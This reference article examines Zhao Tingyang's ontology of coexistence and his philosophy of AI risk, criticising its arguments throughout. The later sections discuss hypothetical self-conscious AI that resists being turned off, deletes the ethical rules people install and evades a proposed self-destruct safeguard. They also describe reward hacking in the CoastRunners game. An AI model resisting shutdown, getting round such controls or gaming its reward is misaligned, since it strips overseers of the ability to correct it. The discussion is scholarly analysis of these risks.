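# Zhao Tingyang's ontology of coexistence and artificial intelligence

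## What does "coexistence precedes existence" mean?

Zhao Tingyang (born 1961) is a Chinese philosopher at the Institute of Philosophy of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) in Beijing. He became known for *The Tianxia System* (2005), a proposal for a world order without outsiders. His later books include a treatise on metaphysics, *The Fulcrum of First Philosophy* (2013, in Chinese), and *All under Heaven* (English edition 2021). He has also written on artificial intelligence (AI) since the late 2010s. Much of this work is based on one theory, the ontology of coexistence (共在存在论). In this theory, relations with others come before any individual in the human world and make that individual's existence possible. Zhao's slogan for this is "coexistence precedes existence".

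Ontology is the branch of philosophy that asks what exists and what it means to exist. Xiao and Liu, in *Stepping out of Monotheistic Religion, but not yet out of Monotheism*, a review of Zhao's published letters with the French anthropologist Alain Le Pichon, describe it as a search for the ultimate reasons why there is a world at all. A philosopher who proposes an ontology usually picks a basic unit, such as the atom or the mind, and explains everything else in terms of it. In a Berlin debate of November 2019, which Zhao, Feger and colleagues published as *柏林论辩* ("Berlin Debates"), Zhao compared such units to genes, because they determine in advance which questions will count as important in a philosophy. He takes the relation as his basic unit, whereas modern European philosophy took the individual.

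### From things to deeds

The most compact English statement of the theory, Zhao's *The Ontology of Coexistence* (*Diogenes*, 2012), starts by separating things from facta. A thing (物) simply is what it is, while a factum (事) is something somebody did, or the result of it. A mountain is a thing, and a treaty that draws a border along its ridge is a factum. A factum is therefore not a "fact" in the English sense of a true statement. In Zhao's view, nature is complete and poses no problem of its own, and science can describe it. Facta do pose problems, because people could have acted differently and others can ask why they acted as they did. He would therefore leave to God the question of why anything exists, and have philosophers ask about the world that humans have made and are still making.

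From this he draws the formula "to be is to do". A school or a currency, unlike a stone, lasts only as long as people keep doing certain things, and for Zhao the people in that world are what they do. He also thinks the formula closes the gap that David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, found between "is" and "ought". People make facta out of preferences and values, so what exists in the human world comes from what somebody thought ought to exist. Ralph Weber of the University of Basel objected in the Berlin debate that this dissolves a distinction worth keeping. Zhao answered that Hume was right about knowledge but that makers are a special case, since God creates by willing and human beings, in a small way, choose among possible "oughts" and bring them about. That explains how values cause institutions, but it doesn't show that the values were good. Slave-owners also built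 a world out of their preferences. Zhao's answer also leaves Hume's point intact, because that point concerned what one may infer.

René Descartes looked for something he could not doubt and found it in his own thinking: *cogito ergo sum*, "I think, therefore I am". Zhao next replaces this with *facio*, "I do". A person can think with nobody else around, and Zhao writes that the self this proves is "actually nobody and nowhere". Doing something requires a response from other people, who can permit or block it, help or refuse, and who strongly influence what it counts as. For example, an offer becomes a sale only when a buyer accepts it. Through such responses, the doer becomes a particular person in a particular place.

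Zhao draws the contrast between thinking and doing too sharply. People think in languages that others taught them, so thinking is not very solitary, and a person can dig a garden on an uninhabited island without anyone responding. It does seem right that most of the deeds that make up a human life (promising, teaching, trading, marrying, governing) require another person, and Zhao needs only this weaker claim.

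The core of the argument is a claim about relations, which logicians write as xRy ("x has relation R with y"). A relation between things usually leaves them unchanged. A cup to the left of a plate would be the same cup on the right. In the world of facta, Zhao argues, R determines who x and y are. A creditor, for example, is a creditor only while somebody owes them a debt. His own example is goodness, since a person can be good only to someone, within some relationship. *A Political World Philosophy in terms of All-under-heaven (Tian-xia)* (Zhao 2009) made the broader claim that nothing, including a stone, can be what it is except through its relations. The 2012 version, limited to the world of facta, is much easier to defend.

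Zhao concludes that a person's existence is "possible and meaningful if and only if" that person coexists with others, so coexistence comes first.

### Causal, conceptual or moral?

Zhao's premise that someone exists if and only if they coexist does not by itself establish that coexistence precedes existence. The premise equally means that someone coexists if and only if they exist, so it gives neither priority. (One direction is trivial, since nobody can coexist without existing.) For coexistence to be prior, it must also explain existence. Whether it does depends on what it means to say that a human life needs others.

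"Coexistence precedes existence" might be a causal claim, since no infant survives without care and no child learns to speak alone. That is true, but it shows only that other people, such as one's parents, come first, not that relations are more basic than the people in them. Causal dependence is also too weak a basis for an ontology, since human beings depend on oxygen in the same way. A hermit who grew up in a village and left it for good would be a counterexample to any claim that existing requires company now.

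On a moral reading, the slogan means that a life without others is not worth much. Many people would agree, and Zhao's phrase "possible and meaningful" suggests this reading because it joins two different conditions. A castaway's life is possible, whether or not it is meaningful. If the slogan makes only this moral point, coexistence has priority in value, but the individual can still be ontologically prior.

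The conceptual reading works better. Being a teacher, a friend or a citizen consists in standing in certain relations, so in these cases the relation explains the status. Zhao's own qualification suggests this reading. He writes that to develop a relationship is "ontologically, though not physically" to change who we are. The relationship changes who somebody is among other people but leaves the body as it was. This reading also answers the objection that a relation needs two things to relate, because the two organisms exist before the friendship but become friends only through it.

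This narrows the thesis to people as *somebody*, such as a wife or a teacher. A woman who stops being either still exists. To cover her existence too, Zhao would have to add that being a person at all is a status which others confer. He comes close, citing the Confucian view that a creature becomes human only through relating to others, but he asserts this more than he argues for it. In the Berlin debate he argued differently. He said that the power to say "no" gives people possibilities, and so a choice about how to exist, that to exist is to want to go on existing, and that to exist is to exist with others. He called this last step self-evident, but it is the step a doubter would want him to argue for. Later in the debate Walter Pfannkuche of the University of Kassel accused him of circularity in his account of political legitimacy, and Zhao admitted that his basic assumptions are circular.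 He said that perhaps every philosophy has some such circle, and compared his own with David Hilbert's geometry, in which, as he understood it, the basic terms define one another. This is a fair reply, but circular definitions don't give anyone who doubts them a reason to accept them.

A second limit is that even if relations come first, they need not be good. Enemies coexist too, and master and slave define each other as thoroughly as friends do.

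### An imagined argument with Levinas

Sun Xiangchen, in *超越存在与存在的高贵化* (2021) ("Beyond Being and the Ennobling of Being"), tested the theory by imagining a conversation between Zhao and Emmanuel Levinas (1906–1995), the French Jewish philosopher who put ethics before ontology. Both want to move away from Descartes's solitary thinker, but they disagree about how other people come into the account.

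For Zhao, we encounter others in the course of doing something, as partners or as obstacles. Levinas would find this too indirect. He holds that the first event is meeting another person face to face, which places us under the command "you shall not kill" before we have any dealings with that person. The relation is also unequal, because I answer to the other and stand below them. Sun imagines Levinas objecting that Zhao resembles Martin Heidegger, for whom other people also appear through practical dealings with the world. The reply on Zhao's behalf is that real relations are more complex than a one-way duty, since people try to weaken each other's power to obstruct them while also needing each other. On this view, a person doesn't have to treat the other as sacred and only needs to be willing to give first.

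Levinas has the stronger argument on freedom. Zhao holds that people enter the world of facta by freely choosing how to go on existing. Levinas, as Sun presents him, objects that if my free act creates the shared world, then the individual comes first, and the priority of freedom contradicts the priority of coexistence. Zhao could answer that before the act there was only a physical individual, and that the person who counts as its author comes into being along with the affair itself. That answer is consistent, but it means that author and relation arise together and neither precedes the other, which is all that "if and only if" supports. In a more recent restatement, *天下理论的先验逻辑* ("The Transcendental Logic of Tianxia Theory"), Zhao (2024) derives the principles of freedom from the possible relations between subjects instead of from within each one, but still assumes that many free subjects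 exist.

Their third disagreement is about ethics. Zhao denies that ethics can come first, because every ethical system assumes some values that a sceptic can doubt. He treats ordinary moral rules as what free agents agree on after long bargaining, and calls conduct noble when it goes beyond justice. Levinas would ask where such conduct comes from. Game theory can explain why cooperation benefits people, but not why anyone dies for a stranger, and Sun quotes Zhao admitting in a 2020 book that self-sacrifice remains a riddle to him. Zhao has a practical reply, which he gave to a different critic in Berlin, that there are too few altruists to hold a society together. Still, Levinas has found a real weakness. If others matter because I need them in order to act, a person who can do nothing for anybody has only a weak claim on me. The 2012 paper includes a duty to help people in difficulty unconditionally,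 but Zhao takes it from Confucianism rather than deriving it from the facio.

### Relational rationality

Coexistence can be miserable, so Zhao needs an account of how to coexist well, and he starts with what it means to be rational. Economists usually picture a rational person as one who seeks the largest gain for themselves. In *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy*, an interview with Hanafi (2024), Zhao briefly defines relational rationality as putting the reduction of mutual hostility ahead of maximising exclusive interest. The reason given in the 2012 paper is that most of the best things a person can have are shared. Friendship, trust and a happy family exist only between people, so nobody can take a share away for themselves. A person who looks only for exclusive gains will miss these things and so do badly even by their own standard.

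Zhao also thinks that talking is not enough by itself. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas hoped that people who argue sincerely under fair conditions would come to agree. Zhao objects that people can understand each other perfectly and still not accept each other. In his terms, a meeting of minds does not solve the problem of hearts, since people's acceptance of others depends on what those others do.

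Pfannkuche asked Zhao whether any of this requires a new kind of rationality. The philosopher David Gauthier had already argued that self-interested people do best by keeping to fair rules, because others then trust them and cooperate. Zhao replied that individual rationality can lead to a fair division (1+1=2), to mutual ruin (1−1=0) or to one side taking nearly everything (2+0=2), while relational rationality aims at 1+1=3. He gave the example of Chinese villagers who used to build each other's houses and bring in each other's harvests without pay, and without keeping count of who gained more. But a surplus from cooperation depends on the payoffs, and Gauthier's self-interested cooperator would pursue it too. Relational rationality differs in the order of its aims, putting the avoidance of hostility first. Zhao wanted it to work alongside individual rationality, not replace it.

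The 2012 paper goes on to four principles for the best form of coexistence.

- **Inclusion of all peoples.** No people or culture is an outsider or an ideological enemy. Zhao's Tianxia system shares this principle.
- **Universal benefit.** Arrangements must in practice benefit everybody, by the standard that he names Confucian Improvement.
- **No negative retribution.** A strategy is acceptable if it does not rebound on its user once everyone adopts it. Arms races, trade wars, financial fraud and pollution all fail.
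- **Priority of obligations over rights.** Rights cannot protect themselves. Each person's rights are secure only because other people accept duties.

The third principle resembles Immanuel Kant's test, which asks whether one could consistently will that everyone act on the same rule. Zhao instead asks what would happen if everyone did. He complains that even egoism can be made to pass Kant's test.

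The fourth is in tension with the first. Zhao wants to exclude nobody, yet he also calls the Confucian obligations an "absolute and necessary qualification" for being truly human, and a person can lack a qualification. In Berlin he proposed a partial solution. Everyone receives all human rights at birth, as a kind of advance, and loses a right only by violating the same right in somebody else. This covers infants, who have had no chance to fulfil any duties. It also means that people must meet conditions to stay in good standing within Zhao's coexistence.

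### Confucian Improvement

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The standard is weak, because a change can meet it by giving one person a fortune and everybody else nothing. Pfannkuche pointed out that even a slave society can have Pareto improvements.

Zhao wants each player's gains to depend on the other's. His definition, which he first gave in the 2009 paper and repeated in 2012, has two parts. First, for any two players, "X benefits if Y also benefits, and loses if Y loses". Second, promoting Y's fulfilment becomes X's dominant strategy, the choice that serves X best whatever Y does, and the same holds for Y. In later statements he says more briefly that one improves if and only if all others improve. The idea goes back to a saying of Confucius that whoever wishes to be established helps others to be established.

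The numbers in this example are this reference's, not Zhao's. Two neighbours, A and B, can each help the other or not. A neighbour who helps loses 2, and the other gains 5. The table shows the net result for A, then for B.

| | Each keeps their own result | They split the total equally |
|---|---|---|
| Both help | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only A helps | −2, 5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Only B helps | 5, −2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
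| Neither helps | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If each keeps their own result, not helping is the dominant strategy, because A is better off by 2 staying at home whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both end with nothing when they could have had 3 each. If they split the total equally, each act of helping raises the total by 3 (5 gained minus 2 lost) and the helper's share by 1.5, whatever the other does. Helping is then the dominant strategy, and neither can gain unless the other gains too.

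Both neighbours look after themselves in both columns, so the sharing rule alone explains the different outcomes. Confucian Improvement is therefore best understood as a property of arrangements, and the hard question is who keeps the arrangement going. If only A helps, B holds 5 and has to hand over 3.5, which B would rather not do. Luise Müller of the Dresden University of Technology asked Zhao in Berlin whether people would stick to such a scheme because of a central power that punishes defectors, altruism, or something else. He replied that stable rules come from either old custom or strong authority, that modern life has worn away old custom, and that he distrusts strong authority. He hoped for a suitable institution but said he had no practical strategy to offer.

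The definition also does not require fair shares. If A takes 90 percent of the total and B takes 10 percent, each act of helping adds 2.7 to A and 0.3 to B. Helping is still the dominant strategy for both, and each still gains only when the other does, so the arrangement meets Zhao's definition even though B gets very little. Stefan Gosepath of the Free University of Berlin argued more generally that Confucian Improvement does not guarantee equality, and that where one party is much stronger, it may be rational for that party to keep the others down for a very long time. Zhao conceded that there is no such guarantee but did not consider this much of a problem, because he thinks the modern passion for equality has gone too far.

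He agreed completely with Gosepath about domination. He cited Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which alien civilisations recognise no morality, and said that ethics exists only in a society where everyone is weak. He called the fact that all human beings are weak their "ontological luck". On this account, people treat one another fairly because none of them is strong enough to do without the others.

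## Why does Zhao think self-conscious AI would threaten humanity?

If people treat one another fairly because they are all weak, a being strong enough to do without people would lack that reason to treat them fairly. Zhao thinks AI could become such a being, but only if it became conscious of itself. He argued this in a 2018 essay on near-term and long-term worries about AI and in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* (2019). His short Chinese book, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes both. Zhou Xuejian explains the book's title in a review, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*. The myth is the arrival of a superintelligence that unsettles humanity's place as the only subject, and the elegy is for what people would lose. Zhou reports that Zhao uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that surpasses general AI in function and is also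 self-conscious, whereas many other writers use the word for capability alone.

Routledge lists an English edition, *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities When AI Speaks Its Mind* (2027), with six essays under the heading "Before ChatGPT" and three under "The ChatGPT Era". The main essays on the dangers of AI are in the first group, so Zhao wrote them before chatbots based on large language models were widely used.

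### Near-term worries

Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, summarised the 2018 essay in *The Bostrom of China?*, an issue of a weekly newsletter. Ding lists four near-term worries: a paradox about self-driving cars (which Zhao distinguishes from the trolley problem), unemployment, estrangement between people, and AI weapons.

Zhao doesn't expect unemployment to last, because earlier technical revolutions replaced old jobs with new ones. He worries more that people will lose the experience of working, and with it much of what gives their lives meaning. His worry about estrangement follows most directly from his ontology. If machines provide every service, people will no longer need one another and will stop mattering to one another. On Zhao's theory this is worse than loneliness, because a person is somebody only through what others do in response to them.

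Zhao also expects people to fight over benefits such as longer lives and greater intelligence. These would be worth most to those who could keep them from everyone else, so a small group might monopolise them, and the excluded majority might prefer mutual destruction to being left out. Zhao thinks such a war could destroy humanity before any superintelligence did.

### An upgrade of existence

Zhao's long-term argument depends on distinguishing a technical upgrade, which makes something better at what it already does, from an upgrade of existence, which turns one kind of being into a more advanced kind. He points out that many viruses, fish and mammals have become almost perfect at what they do without becoming a higher kind of being, and infers that computers won't become subjects merely by getting better at computing. But the example counts against him, because some fish had descendants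 that became human through a long series of small, unplanned changes.

Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University uses the phrase "upgrade of existence" in *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis* (2025) and credits it to Zhao. Yang cites a definition in which a technology or institution upgrades existence when it opens up new possible lives and defines a new possible world. Writing and money would both meet this definition, so it is much looser than one that requires a new kind of being. Only the stricter definition supports Zhao's alarm.

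Yang thinks the word "upgrade" implies too much continuity to describe superintelligence and proposes "leap of existence" instead. The term is modelled on the "leap of faith" that the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard saw in Abraham's readiness to sacrifice his son. Yang writes that people trust today's AI conditionally but may have to trust superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God. The objection about continuity has little force against Zhao, who already denies that technical progress alone leads to the new kind of being. The analogy is also a poor guide to how people should act, because Abraham believed that God was good, and greater intelligence alone is no reason to believe that a machine is good.

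Zhao calls the result a problem of "anti-existence" ("de-existence" in Zhou's translation), meaning that people could create something that ends their own existence. He compares this with the creation story, in which God could safely make creatures with free will because he remained infinitely more powerful than they were. Humans, however, would be making a creature more powerful than themselves.

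Zhao thinks a self-conscious AI could kill people or rule them kindly, and he counts both as disasters. Under a benevolent superintelligence, people would survive but no longer decide what their world would be. Zhao holds that to be is to do, so on his view they would lose a large part of their existence. This is the more original part of his argument, and it applies even if the AI isn't hostile. But it assumes that a protector would leave people with nothing important to do, which isn't obvious. Children and citizens live under stronger powers and still make friends, raise families and govern parts of their own lives.

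Zhao blames the drive to build self-conscious AI on the modern idea that individuals make themselves and that neither nature nor society may define them. Someone who believes this will want to choose the best kind of being to become, and gene editing and AI look like ways to do it. He compares this to medieval scholars, who studied creation to know God and ended up putting humanity in God's place. He also gives a simpler explanation. What is rational for each individual doesn't add up to what is rational for everyone, so each developer may gain by continuing even when all of them would be safer if they stopped.

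### What a Turing machine cannot do

Zhao did not think the AI of his day was dangerous in this way, because he believed computers were too limited. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, following a fixed table of rules. A Turing machine can calculate anything an ordinary computer can, though more slowly, so its limits also apply to the computers that run AI. According to Zhou, Zhao holds that Turing machines cannot deal properly with self-reference or infinity.

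In Zhao's examples, a Turing machine asked for the last decimal of pi would go on calculating for ever, and one asked whether "This sentence is a lie" is true would get stuck in the same way. He admits that people can't solve such problems either, but people can put them aside.

He also appeals to the logician Kurt Gödel. In 1931 Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, if a machine can list them, leaves some arithmetical statements undecided. He did so by constructing a statement that amounts to "this statement cannot be proved". In Zhao's reading, the system of axioms would never have produced this reflection on itself, and Gödel had to force it to. By analogy, no program can step back from its own rules and change them. A machine that could do so would be a "super Turing machine", with free will, and Zhou reports that it could rewrite both its programs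 and the norms of society to suit itself. (In computer science, "super-Turing" usually describes something else, a hypothetical device that calculates what no Turing machine can.)

The argument fails as mathematics. The American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that programs can work on themselves. For any computable procedure g that uses the text of a program and some further input, Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees a program e whose output on every input y is g(e, y), so e carries out the procedure on its own text. A program can therefore print itself, count its own instructions, or write an altered copy of itself and run the copy. A program can also write out a Gödel statement for any suitable list of axioms without human intervention.

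Zhao is right that a Turing machine never changes its basic table of rules, but it can rewrite a program stored on its tape any number of times. Similarly, people can change their minds but not the laws of chemistry that govern their neurons.

Evidence also counts against the claim about infinity. Zhao expected AI to answer questions about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the infinitely many points where a certain function equals zero, but only because people had already done the thinking. Yet in 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, although nobody had a proof to give it. The theorem covers algebras with infinitely many elements.

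Zhao's best reply is that such a proof is a finite string of symbols that follows from axioms people chose. A program can print itself or prove theorems without considering whether its rules are worth keeping. I think this reading is fair, since by reflection Zhao means examining one's rules as a whole and replacing them for reasons of one's own, though Gödel and Turing proved nothing about reflection in this sense.

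Without the mathematical barrier, Zhao has no proof that ordinary computers are safe from an upgrade of existence. He had taken comfort in the thought that scientists would have to install self-consciousness on purpose, but it might also arise unplanned.

### Reflection and language

Zhao's account of self-consciousness relies on language. Qin Zizhong of Hainan University, in *人工智能的心智及其限度* (2022) ("The Mind of Artificial Intelligence and Its Limits"), quotes the two abilities Zhao requires. A self-conscious mind can express anything, so everything becomes a possible object of thought. It can also think about its own thinking, and so learn the rules and limits of that thinking. Natural language provides both abilities. People can, for example, use English to write a dictionary and a grammar of English.

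This is why Zhao thinks the decisive step would be for AI to have its own general language, as powerful as human language. In Zhou's account, an AI with such a language could reinterpret and rebuild every system of programs, including the one it runs on.

Language models pose a problem for this criterion. They can already explain the grammar of the sentences they produce and define the words in them. Either they already meet much of Zhao's condition, or a general language isn't enough for self-consciousness. Zhao could answer that the models learned their language from people, along with the distinctions people care about, and that an AI would be free only in a language it had invented. One objection to this reply is that human children also learn their language from other people.

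Qin accepts Zhao's definition but objects that Zhao explains neither how AI could become self-conscious nor how to test for it. He offers both, using an imaginary robot forest ranger that learns to weigh the value of its task against damage to itself. In one choice, an action that gains 10 for the task would destroy the robot's program, a loss of 10. In a later choice, two routes have the same net value of 5. One gains 5 without damage, and the other gains 8 but breaks hardware, a loss of 3. If the robot learns by itself to take the route without damage, and observers cannot tell its performance from an ordinary person's, Qin counts it as functionally self-conscious.

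The test is too easy, because a programmer could produce the same choice with one line of code that avoids damage when totals are equal, and nobody would call that reflection. Qin has described self-preservation, which a machine could have without any of the understanding Zhao requires.

Jiang Yi (2019), in *A Conceptual Analysis of the Distinction between Artificial Intelligence and Self-Consciousness*, argued that the Chinese debate had to separate these two concepts before anyone could say how they were related. That advice applies to Zhao, who conflates reflection, free will, creativity and consciousness. A system might examine and revise its rules without feeling anything, and an animal that examines no rules can presumably still feel pain.

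In the essays he wrote after ChatGPT's release, Zhao returns to these questions but emphasizes knowledge more than danger. One essay discusses the problems about knowledge that AI "returns to humanity". Another, subtitled "Knower and Maker", discusses the self-reflexivity of consciousness. The last imagines a new Enlightenment founded on "verb-based thinking". He also lectured on this theme at Peking University in March 2025, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Zhao Tingyang* (2025). His interest in verbs and makers continues his older view that to be is to do. It also suggests a question he hardly raised in the earlier essays, namely what people should learn about their own thinking from machines that answer so many of their questions.

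### Self-consciousness or capacity?

Zhao's best-known claim about AI is that the danger lies in self-consciousness, not capacity. He observes that machines have always surpassed people at particular jobs, and that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, threatens nobody. He concludes that people can control any machine that lacks self-awareness, however powerful it becomes. He considers humans the most dangerous creatures on earth because their free will makes every evil deed possible, and he argues that a more powerful being with free will would be even more dangerous.

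Free will also makes every good deed possible, so this shows only what such an AI could do. The claim about control is weaker still. A Go program is harmless because it can only play Go, which is little evidence about a system that writes software and runs laboratories. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, with whom Ding compares Zhao, made an argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) that does not depend on self-consciousness: a very capable system could be dangerous with almost any goal, since more resources and continued operation would help it reach that goal.

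Even a simple program can pursue a goal in ways its makers did not want, and it does not need self-consciousness to do so. In 2016 the AI company OpenAI described a program it had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using points as the reward. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, scoring well without ever finishing the race.

The mistake did no harm because the program could only steer a boat in a game. A system with an equally bad goal and control of a company's computers could do much more damage, whether or not it was self-conscious.

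Zhao could reply that a program with a badly chosen goal is a faulty tool, which people can still retrain or turn off. He would keep the word "threat" for an AI that could refuse both. He could also argue, more boldly, that an AI that resisted being turned off would already be self-conscious to some degree, since it would be setting its own judgement against its instructions. This is somewhat plausible if self-consciousness is defined purely by function. But it would mean that self-consciousness comes in degrees and can grow along with capability, so Zhao could no longer tell people to worry about self-consciousness but not capability.

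### Should AI learn human values?

Zhao thinks that trying to make a powerful AI safe by teaching it to care about people would make it more dangerous. In the 2019 paper he traces all hostility to human desires and values, so an AI that acquired them would also acquire our reasons for making enemies. People also disagree about values, and an AI that learned one group's values might despise everyone else. A self-conscious AI would also have no reason to keep rules that served humans against its own interests, and Zhao expects it would delete them as if they were a virus.

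Zhao would prefer a superintelligence with no desires or values. His model is the Monkey King, a rebel in the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*. The gods could imprison him, but he became safe only when he attained Buddhahood and was free of such attachments.

AI developers have done the opposite. They train language models on examples of good answers and on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Anthropic also trains its model Claude with a written constitution that sets out the values it wants Claude to have. Such training generally makes models more helpful and less likely to give harmful answers.

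Training in human values seems to reduce bad behaviour in these models. Zhao can fairly answer that none of them is a superintelligence in his sense. We can learn little about a model that can reject its training by studying one that cannot, and a model that behaves well in ordinary conversation may not do so when it has something to gain. His question about whose values to teach also remains unanswered, since the developers choose the examples, the judges and the principles.

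An AI with no preferences, which Zhao proposes as the alternative, would have no reason to do one thing rather than another, including anything its owners asked. Once it has a task, it prefers some outcomes to others, and if it cares only about that task, it has no reason to spare people who are in the way. The Monkey King is an odd model for such a machine because he becomes a Buddha, and a Buddha is supposed to have compassion.

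## How does Zhao propose to make advanced AI safe?

Zhao's proposals for AI follow from a broader distrust of unlimited technology. He explained this distrust in "The Infinite Advancement of Technology May Be a Dangerous Gamble", the opening essay of the Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom* (2020), a Chinese collection on AI by seventeen thinkers.

Zhao argues that technology's past success, which leads people to expect more of it, is poor evidence about nuclear weapons and, more recently, AI and gene editing. These could fail in a way that leaves nobody to repair the damage. Technology has succeeded so far, he says, because no invention could yet end civilisation, a situation he thinks changed in 1945. He also thinks modern economies make it hard to stop developing new technology. Stocks and bonds are bets on future growth, and growth depends mostly on new technology, so people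 have very high hopes for the next invention.

Even a small risk becomes large if people keep taking it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of a hundred new technologies independently has a 1 percent chance of destroying civilisation. The chance of surviving all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent.

Zhao considers a limit on technology legitimate when it protects the continued existence of human beings. He takes this standard from the *Book of Changes*, an ancient Chinese manual of divination that later thinkers read as philosophy. His term for it is *shengsheng* (生生), roughly life that goes on producing life. He supports the standard with old Chinese texts that record the invention of nets, ploughs, writing and markets, from which he infers that early people made things to secure a future. He would rule out anything that could destroy the species or its civilisation,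 however useful.

The old texts support him less than he suggests, since they also list weapons, which secure one people's future at another's expense. The rule is also too broad. Laboratory work on viruses could start a pandemic or produce the vaccine that stops one, so a society that gave it up would also be taking a risk. Zhao needs a way to compare the risk of building a technology with the risk of going without it. He could fairly reply that nobody can calculate the risk from superintelligence, and that builders should have to prove a technology safe when people could lose everything.

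Ding lists three safety conditions from Zhao's 2018 essay: boundless energy, a mechanism that destroys an AI if it tries to modify its own program, and a new kind of world politics. Zhao went further in *Intelligence and Wisdom*, writing that no safeguard inside a superintelligence could be foolproof and that the only sure protection is a ban on all-powerful AI that can reflect on itself. This makes the political condition the most important, because somebody has to enforce the ban.

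### Boundless energy

Zhao fears that humans and a superintelligence would compete for energy. He suggests very efficient solar power or stable nuclear fusion, so that neither would have to take energy from the other.

This would remove one cause of conflict, but not the desires that Zhao blames for hostility. He observes that people want some goods, such as power and prestige, because others can't have them, and generating more energy can't increase the supply of those goods. An AI might also want land, metals or computer chips, or want to prevent anyone from turning it off.

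Energy also can't be boundless on Earth, because nearly all the energy people and machines use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If fusion let human energy use grow by 3 percent a year, it would exceed the sunlight absorbed in just under 300 years, and the planet would become too hot to live on well before that. Demand from an AI that could copy itself might grow much faster.

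Even if there were enough energy for both humans and AI, neither would gain anything by helping the other. Abundant energy might make people less safe, because an AI that depends on human engineers for electricity has a reason to keep them alive, and it would lose that reason once it had its own inexhaustible supply.

### A self-destruct mechanism

Zhao's proposal about energy does not address an AI that rewrites the rules people gave it. For that case, he imagines a mechanism that destroys the AI as soon as it tries to alter or delete any part of its program, including this mechanism. He admits that this is a philosopher's fantasy and that scientists would have to find out whether anyone could build it. Zhou reports that Zhao kept the proposal in his 2022 book.

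Banks use a simpler device of this kind, a sealed module that erases its encryption keys when somebody tampers with the casing. It works fairly well because the thief is outside the module and knows less about it than its designers do. A superintelligence would be on the inside, and by Zhao's definition it could examine and replace all its rules. He expects it to delete any ethical code that people install, and he doesn't give a good reason why his proposed mechanism would fare better.

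Zhao's stated reason is Gödel's proof, which he takes to mean that every system has gaps it cannot close. But Gödel's theorem doesn't imply that some programs can't be deleted. Even an AI that couldn't alter itself might write a successor without the mechanism.

The threat of destruction can deter only something that wants to survive, and Zhao hopes that a superintelligence will have no desires. Such an AI wouldn't fear the mechanism, so people would have to rely on the mechanism working every time.

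Engineers would also have to decide what triggers the self-destruct mechanism. Programs that learn change themselves constantly, and some developers want AI to design better AI. In November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office warned in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that AI development might soon involve little or no human work, with systems improving themselves in ways people can't fully understand. Developers who want such systems have no reason to install a mechanism that would destroy those systems.

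Zhao himself also warns that if people came to depend on a superintelligence for survival and it then malfunctioned and destroyed itself, civilisation might return to a time before modern technology. The mechanism would make such self-destruction easier to trigger, since any attempt by the AI to change its program would be enough.

### Why Zhao wants a world order

Zhao doesn't expect ethical appeals to restrain a dangerous technology once capital, technology and political power combine. He also thinks competing states can't restrain it, for the same reason that competing developers don't stop developing it.

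Suppose there are twenty countries, and a risky AI project gives the country that builds it a gain of 10 but causes an expected harm of 2 to every country, including the builder. (These numbers are invented too.) The builder has a net gain of 8, but the world has a net loss of 30 because the total harm is 40. Each country therefore does better by building, whatever the others do. If all twenty build, each gains 10 and loses 40, for a net loss of 30.

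Economists call the harm that falls on others a negative externality. Zhao's remedy is a political system that includes the whole world, so no outsiders are left to bear the harm. He calls it the Tianxia system, after the Chinese for "all under heaven" (天下). In the interview *Tianxia System for a Future World and Peace in the Future*, Zhao (2024) gave "Tianxia" three meanings: the physical world people live in, the shared world of their hearts and minds, and a political system with room for everyone.

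Zhao's historical model is the Zhou dynasty. In about 1046 BC the Zhou, a small people from the west of what is now China, overthrew the much larger Shang state. They were too few to hold it by force alone, so their kings gave lands to relatives, allies and even the family of the defeated dynasty. These lords governed their own territories and owed the king tribute and soldiers. The king claimed a mandate from heaven, which a bad ruler could lose. Zhao admires the Zhou for starting from the order of the whole known world rather than from the state, as modern political theory does.

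In *Tianxia*, Zhao and the French political philosopher Régis Debray discussed a modern version. Zhao gives it three constitutional principles: all nations belong to one shared system, its institutions follow relational rationality, and they also follow Confucian Improvement. Confucian Improvement would forbid the project in the example above because nineteen countries would lose by it.

In the 2024 interview Zhao gave details of some of the institutions. He wants a world currency, a world tax rate and a "smart democracy" in which the public votes on what is desirable and a scientific committee then votes on which of those things are feasible. Members would keep their own cultures and religions, because he wants a common system, not a community of belief.

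The second vote looks weak when applied to AI. A superintelligence could be feasible but unsafe, and many of the people best qualified to judge work for companies that want to build it.

According to Zhou, Zhao holds that only a Tianxia system can manage the world's technological risks. This claim is too strong, because rival states have agreed to limit dangerous technologies without a common government, as in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. But the Soviet Union joined the biological weapons treaty and then ran a large secret programme to make such weapons. Such treaties can reduce a danger, but one state that cheats may be enough to cause a catastrophe, so Zhao's worry is reasonable on that point.

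### Would tianxia be a new empire?

Callahan (2008) made the best-known criticism of tianxia in *Chinese visions of world order*. He concluded that it would update imperial China's hierarchy for the twenty-first century, creating a new hegemony (the dominance of one power over the others) rather than taking the world beyond hegemony. He expected tianxia to matter most in China's domestic politics, where it blurs the difference between empire and globalism.

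Debray's version of the worry is more practical. He asks in what language anyone would write the world constitution, who would choose the judges of its highest court, and where the capital would be. He thinks every federation needs a dominant power to create it, and that a world federation might simply replace an American peace with a Chinese one.

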